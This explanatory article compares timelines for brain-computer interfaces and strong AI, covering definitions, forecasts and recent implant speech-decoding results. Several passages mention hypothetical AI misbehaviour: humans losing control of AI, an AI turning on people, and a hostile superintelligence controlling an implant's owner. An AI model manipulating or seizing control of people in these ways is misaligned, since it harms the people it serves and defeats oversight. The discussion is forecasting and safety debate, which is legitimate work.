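# Will brain-computer interfaces or strong AI be achieved first?

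## What are brain-computer interfaces and strong AI, and what would count as achieving each?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or data, stimulates the brain to put information in, or does both. Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work; most forecasters now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have worked towards both since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in separate departments. BCI researchers have mainly wanted to give paralysed people back some movement or speech, while AI researchers have wanted a machine that reasons as generally as a person does.

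Whether brain-computer interfaces or strong AI would come first became a public question when some entrepreneurs proposed the interfaces as a response to AI. Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a maker of brain implants, in 2016. According to Regalado's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, his stated goal was a connection to human brains fast enough for society to keep pace with AI. An interface that arrived long after strong AI would probably come too late for that. But people who argue about the order often have different events in mind, and much of their disagreement disappears once they specify which events they mean.

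### How a brain-computer interface works

Neurons communicate by firing, or sending brief electrical pulses. When someone intends to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that governs movement, fire in a characteristic pattern. In many paralysed people, these neurons still fire in this way years after an injury has cut their connection to the muscles. An interface that reads the brain detects this pattern and puts it to use.

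*Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation* lists the stages of a brain-computer interface: acquiring a signal, extracting its useful features, translating those features, and sending a command to a device, usually with feedback to the user. BrainGate, a research implant that paralysed volunteers have used since 2004, illustrates these stages. Its sensor is a Utah array, a small square of silicon with 100 needles that a surgeon pushes into the motor cortex. Each needle picks up voltage from the few neurons around it. The system extracts a feature from that voltage, for instance how often the neurons near each needle are firing. A decoder, a program that has learned how firing relates to intended movement, converts the features into a command that moves a cursor or a robotic arm. The user watches the cursor and corrects its course.

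Each user has to train the decoder on their own brain activity. Regalado reports that Dennis DeGray, a BrainGate volunteer paralyzed from the neck down, starts each day by imagining a few simple movements, such as drawing a circle, while a neural network relearns how each neuron's activity relates to movement. Signals drift, so adaptive algorithms keep updating the decoder during use, according to IEEE's *Brain-computer Interfaces*. This is some way from mind-reading in the popular sense, because DeGray's decoder relies on examples he has supplied to identify the movements he is attempting.

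Writing to the brain means passing current through electrodes into tissue to change how the neurons there fire. Palmer's *Brains and machines* gives two familiar examples: cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the brain, and deep-brain stimulation, which delivers pulses that help control Parkinson's disease. Deep-brain stimulation changes the brain's state but, unlike a cochlear implant, conveys no information to the patient. Some research systems read and write at once. The user moves a robotic hand by intention, and sensors on the hand drive stimulation of the sensory cortex so that the user feels the contact.

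Definitions differ on how much of this counts as a brain-computer interface (BCI). The BCI Society, the field's professional body, defines a BCI as a system that measures brain activity and converts it into useful output in nearly real time. A BCI may also stimulate the brain, but a device that only stimulates does not qualify. *Brain-Computer Interface Technologies in the Coming Decades* (Lance, Kerick and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a much broader definition. It counts every technology that processes brain signals live to influence how people interact with computers, their surroundings or one another. That would include a headset that detects a driver's fatigue and Mattel's Mindflex, a toy already on sale when the paper was written.

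Whether a device worn on the arm counts as a BCI is also disputed. The startup CTRL-Labs built an armband that picks up the electrical activity of motor neurons and muscles in the forearm, and its founders called it a brain-machine interface. One researcher told Palmer that by this standard, typing on a keyboard is a brain output too. That seems right, and counting the armband would make it very easy for BCIs to come first.

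### The families of sensor

The closer a brain sensor sits to the neurons, the more detail it records and the more surgery it requires. Palmer reports that neuroscientists like to compare the brain to a football stadium. Someone in the street outside can tell from the roar that a team has scored, and an observer in an airship overhead can see which team, but you have to be inside, next to a fan, to learn how the goal came about.

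Electrodes in the cortex, such as the needles of the Utah array or Neuralink's flexible threads, sit closest to the neurons. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* points out that only these electrodes can detect individual neurons firing. But a surgeon has to open the skull to implant them, and scar tissue can later weaken the signal. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography, or ECoG) record the combined activity of patches a few millimetres across. They damage tissue less but still require an opening in the skull.

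Placing electrodes in a blood vessel avoids open-brain surgery. The stentrode, a mesh tube studded with electrodes, enters through the neck, travels up to a vessel over the brain, and expands against the vessel's wall. The motive for this design, according to *Motor Cortex Coverage Predicts Signal Strength of a Stentrode Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface*, is that open-brain surgery limits how widely other implants can be adopted.

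Outside the head there are five main methods:

- Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp. Each electrode receives the summed activity of thousands of neurons, as *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface* explains, after skull and skin have blurred it.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same activity produces, conventionally in a room with shielding against the Earth's own field.
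- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates changes in blood oxygen, a delayed sign of neural activity. The scanner is large and expensive.
- Near-infrared light tracks blood oxygen too, with much smaller equipment, though it reaches only the outer few millimetres of the cortex.
- Ultrasound can track blood flow in fine detail. The sharpest results need a way past the bone, and *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* for that reason files functional ultrasound under invasive methods, with the probe inside the skull.

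Magnetic pulses, weak electric currents and focused ultrasound can also stimulate the brain from outside the skull, so a non-invasive interface can in principle send signals to the brain as well as record its activity.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle coined the phrase "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program would actually understand, not merely simulate understanding. Forecasters ask only whether a machine can do work such as a scientist's or a lawyer's, which is a separate question. Some sources still use Searle's sense. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, for example, treats consciousness as the defining feature of strong AI and ability as the defining feature of AGI.

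Even setting consciousness aside, general ability comes in degrees. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposes a scale based on time. To qualify as a "t-AGI", a system has to outperform the majority of specialists at most kinds of mental work when each specialist has only time *t* to finish. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia quickly. A one-minute AGI has to justify an opinion or answer questions about a short passage. When *t* is hours or months, the tasks become projects. A system can be far ahead of people at one end of the scale and behind them at the other. Two forecasters who both write "AGI" may mean points on this scale that are years of development apart.

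### What would count as achieving a brain-computer interface

The least demanding standard for achieving brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) is a first working device in a person, which researchers met long ago. In 1964 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter reported that a patient with electrodes in the motor cortex had changed the slides on a projector by neural activity alone. The first long-term implant followed in 1998. People still apply this standard to particular companies. Jgalt (2022), a user of the forecasting website Metaculus, which pools its members' forecasts, asked when a device would be "in a living human", and the question resolved to 28 January 2024, the day of Neuralink's first human implant. By this standard BCIs came first, since no definition of strong AI that forecasters use puts its arrival before 1998.

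The medical endpoint is a BCI approved and sold to treat patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve one. It treats such implants as high-risk devices and expects clinical trials to show that they are safe and work for a stated use. News reports often confuse approval with two earlier steps that don't allow a company to sell its device. Permission to run a trial lets the company implant the device in volunteers, and "breakthrough" designation marks a device as promising and speeds up its review.

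Under a loose definition of a BCI, this endpoint, too, has already been reached. Surgeons have fitted Parkinson's patients with stimulators for decades, and the company NeuroPace sells an approved implant that would count as a BCI because it detects the onset of a seizure and delivers a pulse to stop it. People who debate whether BCIs or strong AI will come first nearly always mean something narrower, an implant that decodes what a paralysed person is trying to do or say. They also need to name a regulator, because approval in one country does not carry over to another.

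The consumer endpoint is a BCI lawfully sold to healthy people and used by at least a million of them. Some public forecasting questions cover only part of this endpoint, the permission to sell, and could resolve "yes" with no customers. Metaculus' *When will the US FDA grant Neuralink permission to sell* covers only Neuralink's right to implant "general consumers". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA grant market approval for a brain-computer interface* (2025) covers implants from any company but not headsets, and requires that the approval papers "affirmatively indicate usage in able-bodied individuals".

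Other questions measure use. *By what year will non-invasive brain-computer interfaces for general consumers be used*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, sets the threshold at more than a million people. The device must need no surgery, and its main purpose must not be treating or monitoring a health condition. Signals taken from the eye, the spine or motor neurons outside the skull do not count, which excludes the CTRL-Labs armband. The criteria don't specify how often a person has to use the device, so a headband that more than a million people try for a week and then abandon might count. Manifold's *Will cheap, portable, general purpose non-invasive brain-computer interfaces be commercially available* has no minimum number of users, but the device must cost no more than an average smartphone and connect to almost any computer. Metaculus' *When will Brain-Computer Interfaces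 (BCI) reach smartphone-level market penetration?* (2024) sets a much higher threshold than either, which would mean billions of users.

In the United States, a brain implant needs full FDA approval before it goes on sale. A wearable device with no medical claim needs no test of safety or effectiveness first, according to the National Academies' *Brain-Machine and Related Neural Interface Technologies* (2023), the record of an expert workshop. A company with a headband can therefore reach the consumer endpoint without applying to the FDA, and the hard part is making something that a million people want to wear.

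The enhancement endpoint is a BCI that lets healthy people think or work measurably better than they can with a screen, keyboard and voice. This baseline matters because a cursor moved by intention is a great gain for a paralysed person who had no cursor, but may be worse than a mouse for someone with working hands. Jaimie Henderson, the neurosurgeon who placed DeGray's implants, told Regalado that he could not see what benefit able-bodied people would get from any interface of the time. Cindy Chestek of the University of Michigan predicted at the National Academies workshop that the devices will not make people smarter.

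Enhancement and mass sales can each occur without the other. A million people might wear headbands that help them relax but don't improve their work, and a laboratory might improve the performance of a dozen volunteers with a device that nobody can buy. None of the public questions above includes enhancement as a criterion, though the Manifold question on a million users mentions it as one of several possible applications.

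The merger endpoint is a two-way link with enough bandwidth for a person and an AI system to work as one mind. Regalado quotes Neuralink's eventual goal as "a whole brain interface capable of more closely connecting biological and artificial intelligence", which he reckons would take a connection to thousands or millions of neurons at once. Bryan Johnson, who founded the neurotechnology company Kernel, has described people acquiring new skills at will and communicating telepathically. Nobody has written resolution criteria for any of this, and it is hard to see how anyone would, because there is no agreed test for "one mind". Regalado remarks that the merger of humans and AI has in certain ways begun, because an AI program interprets the firing of DeGray's neurons. If that counts as merger, it happened some years ago. Musk and Johnson plainly want a link that lets the AI contribute to the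 thinking itself, whereas DeGray's decoder only carries out what he has already decided.

### What would count as achieving strong AI

The easiest AI endpoint in common use is a fixed set of tests. Metaculus first titled its version *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and later renamed it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Metaculus also runs a stricter question on the "first general AI system", and Manifold copied its criteria for the market *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each question has four criteria, and a system must meet all of them.

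| Kind of test | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system", in the wording Manifold copied |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize: judges chat with a hidden partner and try to tell machine from human | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges do their best to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas, short sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve | At least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad question-and-answer set |
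| Formal problems | Beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems right, counting one answer per problem |
| Acting | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, with suitable robot hands |

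Both questions require a "single unified software system" rather than a bundle of specialised programs. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in the game. Metaculus says this is not meant as a test of introspection, so Searle's question does not affect the outcome. For weakly general AI, a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough, and the question's author and two AI experts vote if there is a dispute.

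People can check the result of a fixed test, but someone has to run it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four parts of the weaker question because it is the only one with an opponent. That may be right, but a laboratory whose system does useful work all day also has little commercial reason to train it to pass for human in front of hostile judges, or to test it on a video game from 1984. The question could therefore stay open well after most people would say that the ability exists.

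80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a different problem with the stricter version. The definition may be too hard to meet because it requires assembling the model car. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do remote office jobs well without being able to assemble anything. The definition is also too easy, because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. A system might pass all four parts and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

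The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI by performance in occupations rather than on set tests. The system must be commercially available and, in every primarily non-physical occupation, able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as achieved when more than half of the institute's expert panel agree that such a system exists.

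That definition is demanding because of the word "every". A system that surpassed nearly all accountants, programmers and physicists but not judges or film editors would not meet it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses a similar definition under which machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. This definition requires machines to cover less of the work but is stricter about cost. The institute would accept an AI lawyer that cost five times as much as a human lawyer, while FutureSearch would not.

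AI that can do AI research unaided is a narrower endpoint. Such a system would choose what to investigate, run the experiments, judge the results and produce better AI systems without a person directing it. A system that writes most of a laboratory's code does not qualify if people still decide what the code is for. Forecasters single out AI research because a system that can improve AI might quickly lead to the remaining endpoints. This endpoint could come before the institute's AGI because it doesn't require a system to do the work of lawyers or accountants. It could also come after, because the institute's definition allows a system to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and choosing the direction of research might be among those tasks.

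Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. IBM notes that AGI does not require it, and Metaculus treats it as a later event, asking separately how many months will pass between a weakly general system and the first superintelligent one. "Far exceeds" is about as hard to define as "one mind", though a superintelligence would at least produce evidence that people could check, such as proofs and inventions.

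### The same facts and two different winners

Suppose a neurosurgeon and a software engineer agree on everything that will happen in the future. First, a chatbot passes the four tests for weakly general AI. Then a regulator approves an implant that lets paralysed people speak and use a computer. After that comes superintelligence, and finally a two-way link that joins a person and an AI system into something like one mind.

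A surgeon and an engineer could agree on every event and still disagree about which technology came first, because they define both terms differently. The surgeon considers a BCI achieved when she can prescribe it, and takes "strong AI" to mean the superintelligence that people worry about, so she answers BCIs. The engineer counts chatbots as strong AI but doesn't count an implant that moves a cursor as a real BCI. He thinks a real one would merge the human mind with a machine, so he answers AI.

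New evidence about the near future might not help them either. If the regulator approved the implant before the chatbot passed its tests, both would give the same answers as before, because each compares an early endpoint for one technology with a late endpoint for the other. The answer is more likely to change when the endpoints are closer together. That one change of order would reverse the answer to whether an approved implant or a test-passing chatbot comes first. Whether merger or superintelligence comes first would depend on whether humans can build a wide link to the brain without a superintelligence's help.

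## Who has said which will come first?

The few people who have predicted dates for both technologies in one forecast expect strong AI to arrive before any interface that improves a healthy mind. People who expect interfaces early, such as Elon Musk, have usually predicted a date for only one of the two. Almost everyone in this argument is comparing AGI or superintelligence with interfaces that enhance human minds or merge them with AI, rather than with implants for paralysed patients.

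### People who expect AI first

Jed McCaleb, a software entrepreneur, made the plainest comparison. In *We have to Upgrade*, a March 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, McCaleb (2023) argued that the future can go well for humans only if they become superintelligent themselves. He thought this "upgrade" would be possible in about 15 years, around 2038. But he expected AGI in three or four years, in 2026 or 2027, and thought humans would lose control of AI two or three years after that, around 2029. That would leave only about six years to complete the upgrade.

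McCaleb gave wide margins of error, widest for the upgrade. He called Neuralink's work a step in the right direction but said he wasn't sure how an upgrade would work, so his figure of 15 years is largely a guess. The order doesn't depend much on the exact figure, though, because AGI could arrive ten years later than he expected and still come first.

Some readers who replied to *We have to Upgrade* thought 15 years was far too short a time to upgrade human intelligence. One put the chance at "essentially zero". This reader argued that nobody knows how to raise average human intelligence by much, and that even a prototype that already worked in chimpanzees would probably need 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and studies before anyone had tested it properly on people. The reader could imagine an upgrade within 30 years if several breakthroughs came quickly, but expected breakthroughs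 that fast almost only in worlds that already had superintelligence, so even an early upgrade would come after AI.

Another reply came from someone who had worked in both fields. They once expected AGI in 80 to 100 years, so they began a doctorate in neuroscience to develop BCIs and genetic enhancement, hoping for results in 15 to 30 years. A few years in, they had raised their estimate for substantial enhancement to 50 to 75 years, partly because academic institutions so heavily obstruct research that aims to improve healthy people. They then moved into machine learning and, after several months studying the remaining obstacles to AGI, expected it in one to five years. This is only one career, and the institutional obstacle is specific to enhancement, so a company developing an implant for paralysed patients does not face it.

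Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the consequences of advanced AI, replied to McCaleb's post two days later. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Shulman (2023) gave no dates but expected the available kinds of enhancement to help people little before AGI. He pointed out that much of the variation in human ability arises early in the brain's development, which makes large gains hard in an adult. He also thought an advanced AGI could quickly develop whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a person's brain, and that this would probably be far more powerful than a BCI. If so, enhancement by BCI might not arrive even after AGI, because a better technology could replace it before it was ready.

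In January 2023, sixteen technical researchers and domain experts met for two hours to discuss whether neurotechnology could help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they saw a major risk that the hardware would arrive after AGI. They expected the most promising approaches for alignment to take the longest. Implants have to be safe and durable, regulators and ethics boards have to review them, and hardware has historically improved more slowly than software.

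Workshop participants ranked six families of approach from fastest to slowest, assuming that neuroscience would progress very well. They did not estimate dates for any of them, and the organisers deliberately left the date of AGI out of the exercise. The warning that AI might come first covered much more than BCIs, since the six families included brain emulation and the study of how humans form values. It does not amount to sixteen forecasts that AI will come first.

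The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts the same order as McCaleb but a much shorter gap. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and direct links between brains and cloud computing in the 2030s.

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed the hope that enhanced humans or brain emulations would arrive before AGI and make alignment unnecessary. A commenter replied that, by general consensus, an interface good enough to extend the brain was unlikely to come before AGI, but had no citations to hand. There may well be such a consensus on these two forums. However, they have many readers in common, and people who read one another's posts don't forecast independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

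Better evidence that enhancement will be slow comes from people who were asked about interfaces and had no AI forecast to defend. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an April 2017 essay by the blogger Tim Urban on Wait But Why, draws on interviews with Musk, members of Neuralink's founding team and outside experts. Ramez Naam, a technologist who has written novels about brain interfaces, told Urban that people might not begin to get them for reasons other than disability for 50 years, and that mass adoption would take longer, though he hoped he was wrong. One neuroscientist was more optimistic and predicted that Urban would have a whole-brain interface in his lifetime.

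Urban traced the disagreement to one unknown, how fast the number of neurons a device can record would grow. At the historical rate, devices would reach a million neurons around the end of the century. If it grew as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, they would reach that in 2034.

### People who expect interfaces soon, or soon enough

One commenter on McCaleb's post thought that much of the work could begin without surgery. The commenter wanted to read the brain with high-end EEG while a computer adjusted its sounds and images to produce particular changes in the signal. The commenter argued that such a system would be less risky than an implant and much faster to develop, but gave no date for enhancement or AGI. The proposal is a reason to expect early experiments, though these could still be a long way from measurably improving anyone's thinking.

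Another reader pointed out that BCIs can earn profits and are visibly useful to many people, so investors might speed them up. Trent McConaghy, an AI entrepreneur, bases his programme, "bci/acc" (BCI accelerationism), on that idea. In an early 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, the host said that McConaghy, in his essay on the subject, put superintelligence perhaps three to ten years away. McConaghy doubts that anyone can slow AI down, since one country or company that refused to stop could dominate the others. He instead wants people to become able to compete with AI.

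McConaghy's slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describe a route that starts with products such as smart glasses, headphones that monitor concentration and non-invasive devices for typing. People then begin to send messages by thinking about them and to retrieve recorded memories. Once they want more than a device outside the head can provide, they accept implants, or optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light. The link carries more data with each generation of device, and the silicon side does more and more of the thinking until the person no longer needs the biological side. McConaghy expects that Western governments will permit this because they fear AI, or that smaller countries will permit it first.

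The slides contain no dates, so McConaghy has not forecast that interfaces will come first. To finish before superintelligence, the whole sequence would have to fit into the three to ten years he allows for AI. Consumer demand might complete the first part that quickly. But glasses and eye-tracking record no brain activity, and their success would not show that millions of healthy people will accept surgery.

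In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first, but he did not say in what order. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley for the year when humans and machines merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were directing what people did and felt, and that it could continue through electrodes in the brain or through close friendship with a chatbot. The essay is therefore not a forecast that BCIs will come early, since a merger through friendship doesn't require one.

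*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away* (Morris, 2024) reported in September 2024 that Altman considered superintelligence possible within that time. Three thousand days from then is December 2032. In 2025, according to TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". Superintelligence by the early 2030s and a slow merger would together suggest that AI comes first, at least if the merger is by implant, but this is inferred from two separate remarks.

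Musk told Urban that people should not develop superintelligence "too far before" they can build a merged brain-computer interface, but he did not say that interfaces would come first. He was worried about the length of that gap and founded Neuralink to shorten it. He ruled out genetic enhancement because a child takes twenty years to become an adult, and he did not think humanity had that long.

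### Keeping pace with AI

Musk's concern about the gap starts with how slowly people communicate. He told Urban that AI will far surpass human intelligence while people are still giving it instructions by speaking or tapping a screen with their thumbs. In his view, an AI that finds people too slow to talk to will act independently of them, and the more separate it is from them, the more likely it is to turn on them.

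Musk thinks a link many times faster would make the AI part of the person. He compared it with the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger, and the cortex, which does the reasoning. People experience both as themselves, and he thinks they could experience an AI layer the same way. He argues that if billions of people had such a layer, the power of AI would be spread among them and would follow their wishes. Without it, even a harmless AI would leave them behind. He said that with an interface "we can actually go along for the ride" (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

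Urban objected that a person with a perfect link would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but said it was a step in the right direction.

Shulman first raises the same objection to the keep-pace argument. He thinks human thinking speed is the bottleneck and communication mostly isn't. If a researcher spends ten minutes thinking about each question and one minute typing it, even a perfect interface would save only one minute in eleven. A helpful AI would also understand speech very well, so the researcher would gain little by sending it raw thoughts.

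He then argues that after AGI arrives, research would keep improving the AI while the human brain stayed much as it was. The human half of the "cyborg" would contribute less and less, until the whole was basically an AI system. Shulman wrote that enhancement would not let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months.

Shulman also objected on safety grounds, seeing little sense in letting an AI that people do not trust read and write to their brains. Fortune similarly wrote that superintelligent machines could use a two-way implant to control its owner. The high-bandwidth link that Musk argues would keep AI on the side of humans would also be the most direct way for a hostile AI to influence them.

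Shulman's argument about bandwidth seems stronger, and Musk concedes much of it in his reply to Urban. Shulman's estimate of a "few weeks or months" is less secure. He doesn't derive it in his comment, and it depends on AI improving very rapidly once it reaches human level. If progress after AGI were slow, enhanced people might keep contributing for years.

They also differ over what it means to keep pace. If the AI layer felt like part of the person, Musk could say the person was keeping up even when the AI did nearly all the thinking. One reader of McCaleb's post defended a version of this, in which people add the interface so gradually that they keep their identity and "the AI thinks your thoughts". Shulman would call the result an AI with a human attached. Deciding between them would require a way to tell whether the human part still controlled anything, and neither side offers one.

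The two arguments set different deadlines for the interface. Musk could accept one that arrived shortly after superintelligence. McCaleb needs the upgrade before people lose control, which by his dates is two or three years after AGI. Shulman thinks enhancement is useful mainly if it reaches many people before AGI, because it would help by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. So although he expects less from BCIs than Musk does, the order matters more on his account, and an interface that came a year after AGI would be nearly useless for keeping up.

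Shulman does mention one use that would not require making people smarter or merging them with AI. An interface might let American and Chinese leaders verify that the other side was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI, which would require a reliable way of reading the brain.

### Which forecasts can already be scored

It is too early to check most of these forecasts, and several have no dates. The table gives the years as each person stated them.

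| Forecast | AI | Interface | Order stated | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk in Wait But Why, April 2017 | Superintelligence, no date | Medical product in about 4 years; use by people without disabilities in 8 to 10 | None; wants a short gap | Medical date missed; the 10 years end in April 2027 |
| Naam in Wait But Why, April 2017 | None | Use for reasons other than disability, perhaps 50 years away | None | Not due |
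| Altman, 2017 | Superhuman AI, no date | Merger; most guesses 2025 to 2075 | None | Too loosely defined to score |
| *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* | AGI, no date | Neurotechnology that helps alignment, no date | AI may come first | No date to score |
| McCaleb, March 2023 | AGI in 3 to 4 years | Human upgrade in about 15 years | AI first | The 4 years end in March 2027 |
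| Shulman, March 2023 | AGI, no date | Substantial enhancement, no date | AI first | No date to score |
| McConaghy on The Jim Rutt Show, early 2024 | Superintelligence in perhaps 3 to 10 years | Human superintelligence, no date | None | Not due |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI in 2029 | Brains linked to the cloud in the 2030s | AI first | Not due |

Musk's medical forecast has failed. He told Urban that Neuralink aimed to bring a product to market for certain severe brain injuries, such as those left by a stroke, in about four years, which meant spring 2021. Neuralink first put an implant in a person in January 2024, in a trial.

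In April 2017, Musk also expected that people with no disability would be able to use the technology in eight to ten years, though he said this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled patients (Fortune, 2017). MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said that healthy people would not be getting implants as computer interfaces by then. The eight years ended in April 2025, and the ten will end in April 2027. Neuralink's current plans make it unlikely that Musk will be right by that date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reported in May 2026 that the company's president planned to begin implanting chips in healthy people by 2030.

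That is thirteen years after the original forecast, and it is only for the first implants, with mass sales presumably later. At the May 2026 event, a transport conference in Tel Aviv that he joined by video, Musk himself talked about patients, using the phrase "Jesus-level technologies" for restoring movement to paralysed people and sight to the blind. Since his medical date slipped by years, it is sensible to treat 2030 as an early estimate for healthy users too.

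Musk has made one other forecast that people can check fairly soon. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) reported in August 2024 that he thought such a win was only a few years off. A professional gamer has working hands and years of practice, so a win would show that an implant can outperform an ordinary controller at one task. It would be a step towards the enhancement endpoint, but would provide little evidence about whether implants help anyone think.

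Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Urban he would be disappointed if 25 years went by without "some progress towards thinking things to computers". That forecast was too easy to be informative, because BrainGate volunteers had already been moving cursors by thought since 2004.

McCaleb's forecast of AGI is the next to fall due, in March 2027. People who define AGI differently may disagree about whether it came true, because he did not define the term in his post beyond treating it as a machine that is really intelligent.

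## How far have implanted interfaces come?

One paralysed man has used a brain implant almost every day for more than a year to talk with his family and keep a full-time job. In March 2026 China approved a simpler implant for sale, apparently the first device approved anywhere that decodes what a paralysed person is trying to do. These implants are all still experimental in the United States, where Neuralink received permission only in November 2026 for the trial that could support an application to sell one.

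### From cursors to typing

The first BrainGate volunteers controlled a cursor. According to Precision Neuroscience (2026), an implant company that John Donoghue now advises, his laboratory at Brown University reported in 2006 that Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down, could open email and play video games with neural signals. Typing with a cursor was slow because the user had to steer it to each letter. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017) described the method at its best in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, and Regalado puts DeGray's record with it at eight correct words a minute.

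DeGray later more than doubled that speed, to 18 words a minute, by imagining he was handwriting on lined paper. Each letter takes a different pen movement, so the decoder can recognise it from the attempt alone.

In March 2026 the BrainGate researchers published results from two people who typed by attempting the usual finger movements. The faster, who has a spinal cord injury, reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The other has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Both used the system where they lived and could calibrate it with as few as 30 sentences, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

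Typing by attempted hand movement has gone from 8 to 22 words a minute in nine years. Speech has more room for improvement, since people converse at about 160 words a minute.

### How a speech decoder works

Like a cursor decoder, a speech decoder reads attempted movements, but of the lips, jaw, tongue and larynx rather than the hand. Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, found activity for all four intermixed in patches of cortex only 3.2 millimetres across. Their participant, a woman with ALS, could no longer speak intelligibly, but her brain still produced distinct patterns for different sounds. Two arrays in her premotor cortex recorded enough to decode her sentences, while two more in Broca's area, long associated with speech, recorded almost nothing useful.

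The most developed system is the one that Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, built for a man with ALS. It works in four steps:

1. Computers filter the voltage at each of 256 electrodes. For every 10 to 20 milliseconds of signal they count the spikes and measure the signal's power.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these measurements into a probability for each English phoneme. Phonemes are the roughly 40 basic sounds that make up words.
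3. A language model, a program that has learned which words tend to follow which, searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sentence that best fits both the phonemes and ordinary English.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice can read them aloud. The researchers modelled it on the man's own voice before his illness.

Suppose the network's output doesn't show whether the man attempted "bat" or "pat". The two words start with similar mouth movements, and Willett and colleagues found that the network tends to confuse sounds like these. If the earlier words were about baseball, the language model will choose "bat".

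The language model greatly affects accuracy. When Willett and colleagues reprocessed their recordings with a better one, the share of wrong words fell from 23.8% to 17.4%, with no change to the implant. But the decoder's mistakes also come out as English. One sentence that Card and colleagues' participant marked as incorrect was "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll". A listener could easily spot that mistake, but could be misled by a wrong sentence that made sense.

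### What the speech studies achieved

In 2021, the leading speech interface used 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain and had a vocabulary of 50 words. Its user, a man who could not speak after a stroke, produced 15.2 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong, according to *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*. Two 2023 studies, one by Willett and colleagues and the other by Metzger and colleagues, easily passed that speed. In the Metzger study, a person with severe paralysis of the limbs and voice produced text, synthetic speech and the movements of a facial avatar. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives that study's speed and error rate, and *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives its vocabulary.

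*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) covered early results for the man with ALS, and a second study, by Card and colleagues, followed him for nearly two years.

| Study | Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Woman with ALS | Two needle arrays (four implanted) | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
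| The same study, small vocabulary | The same woman | The same | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Person with severe limb and vocal paralysis | High-density array | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, 2024 | Man with ALS | 256 needles in four arrays | 125,000 | About 30 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | The same man | The same | 125,000 | 56 in daily use | 0.8% when copying set sentences |

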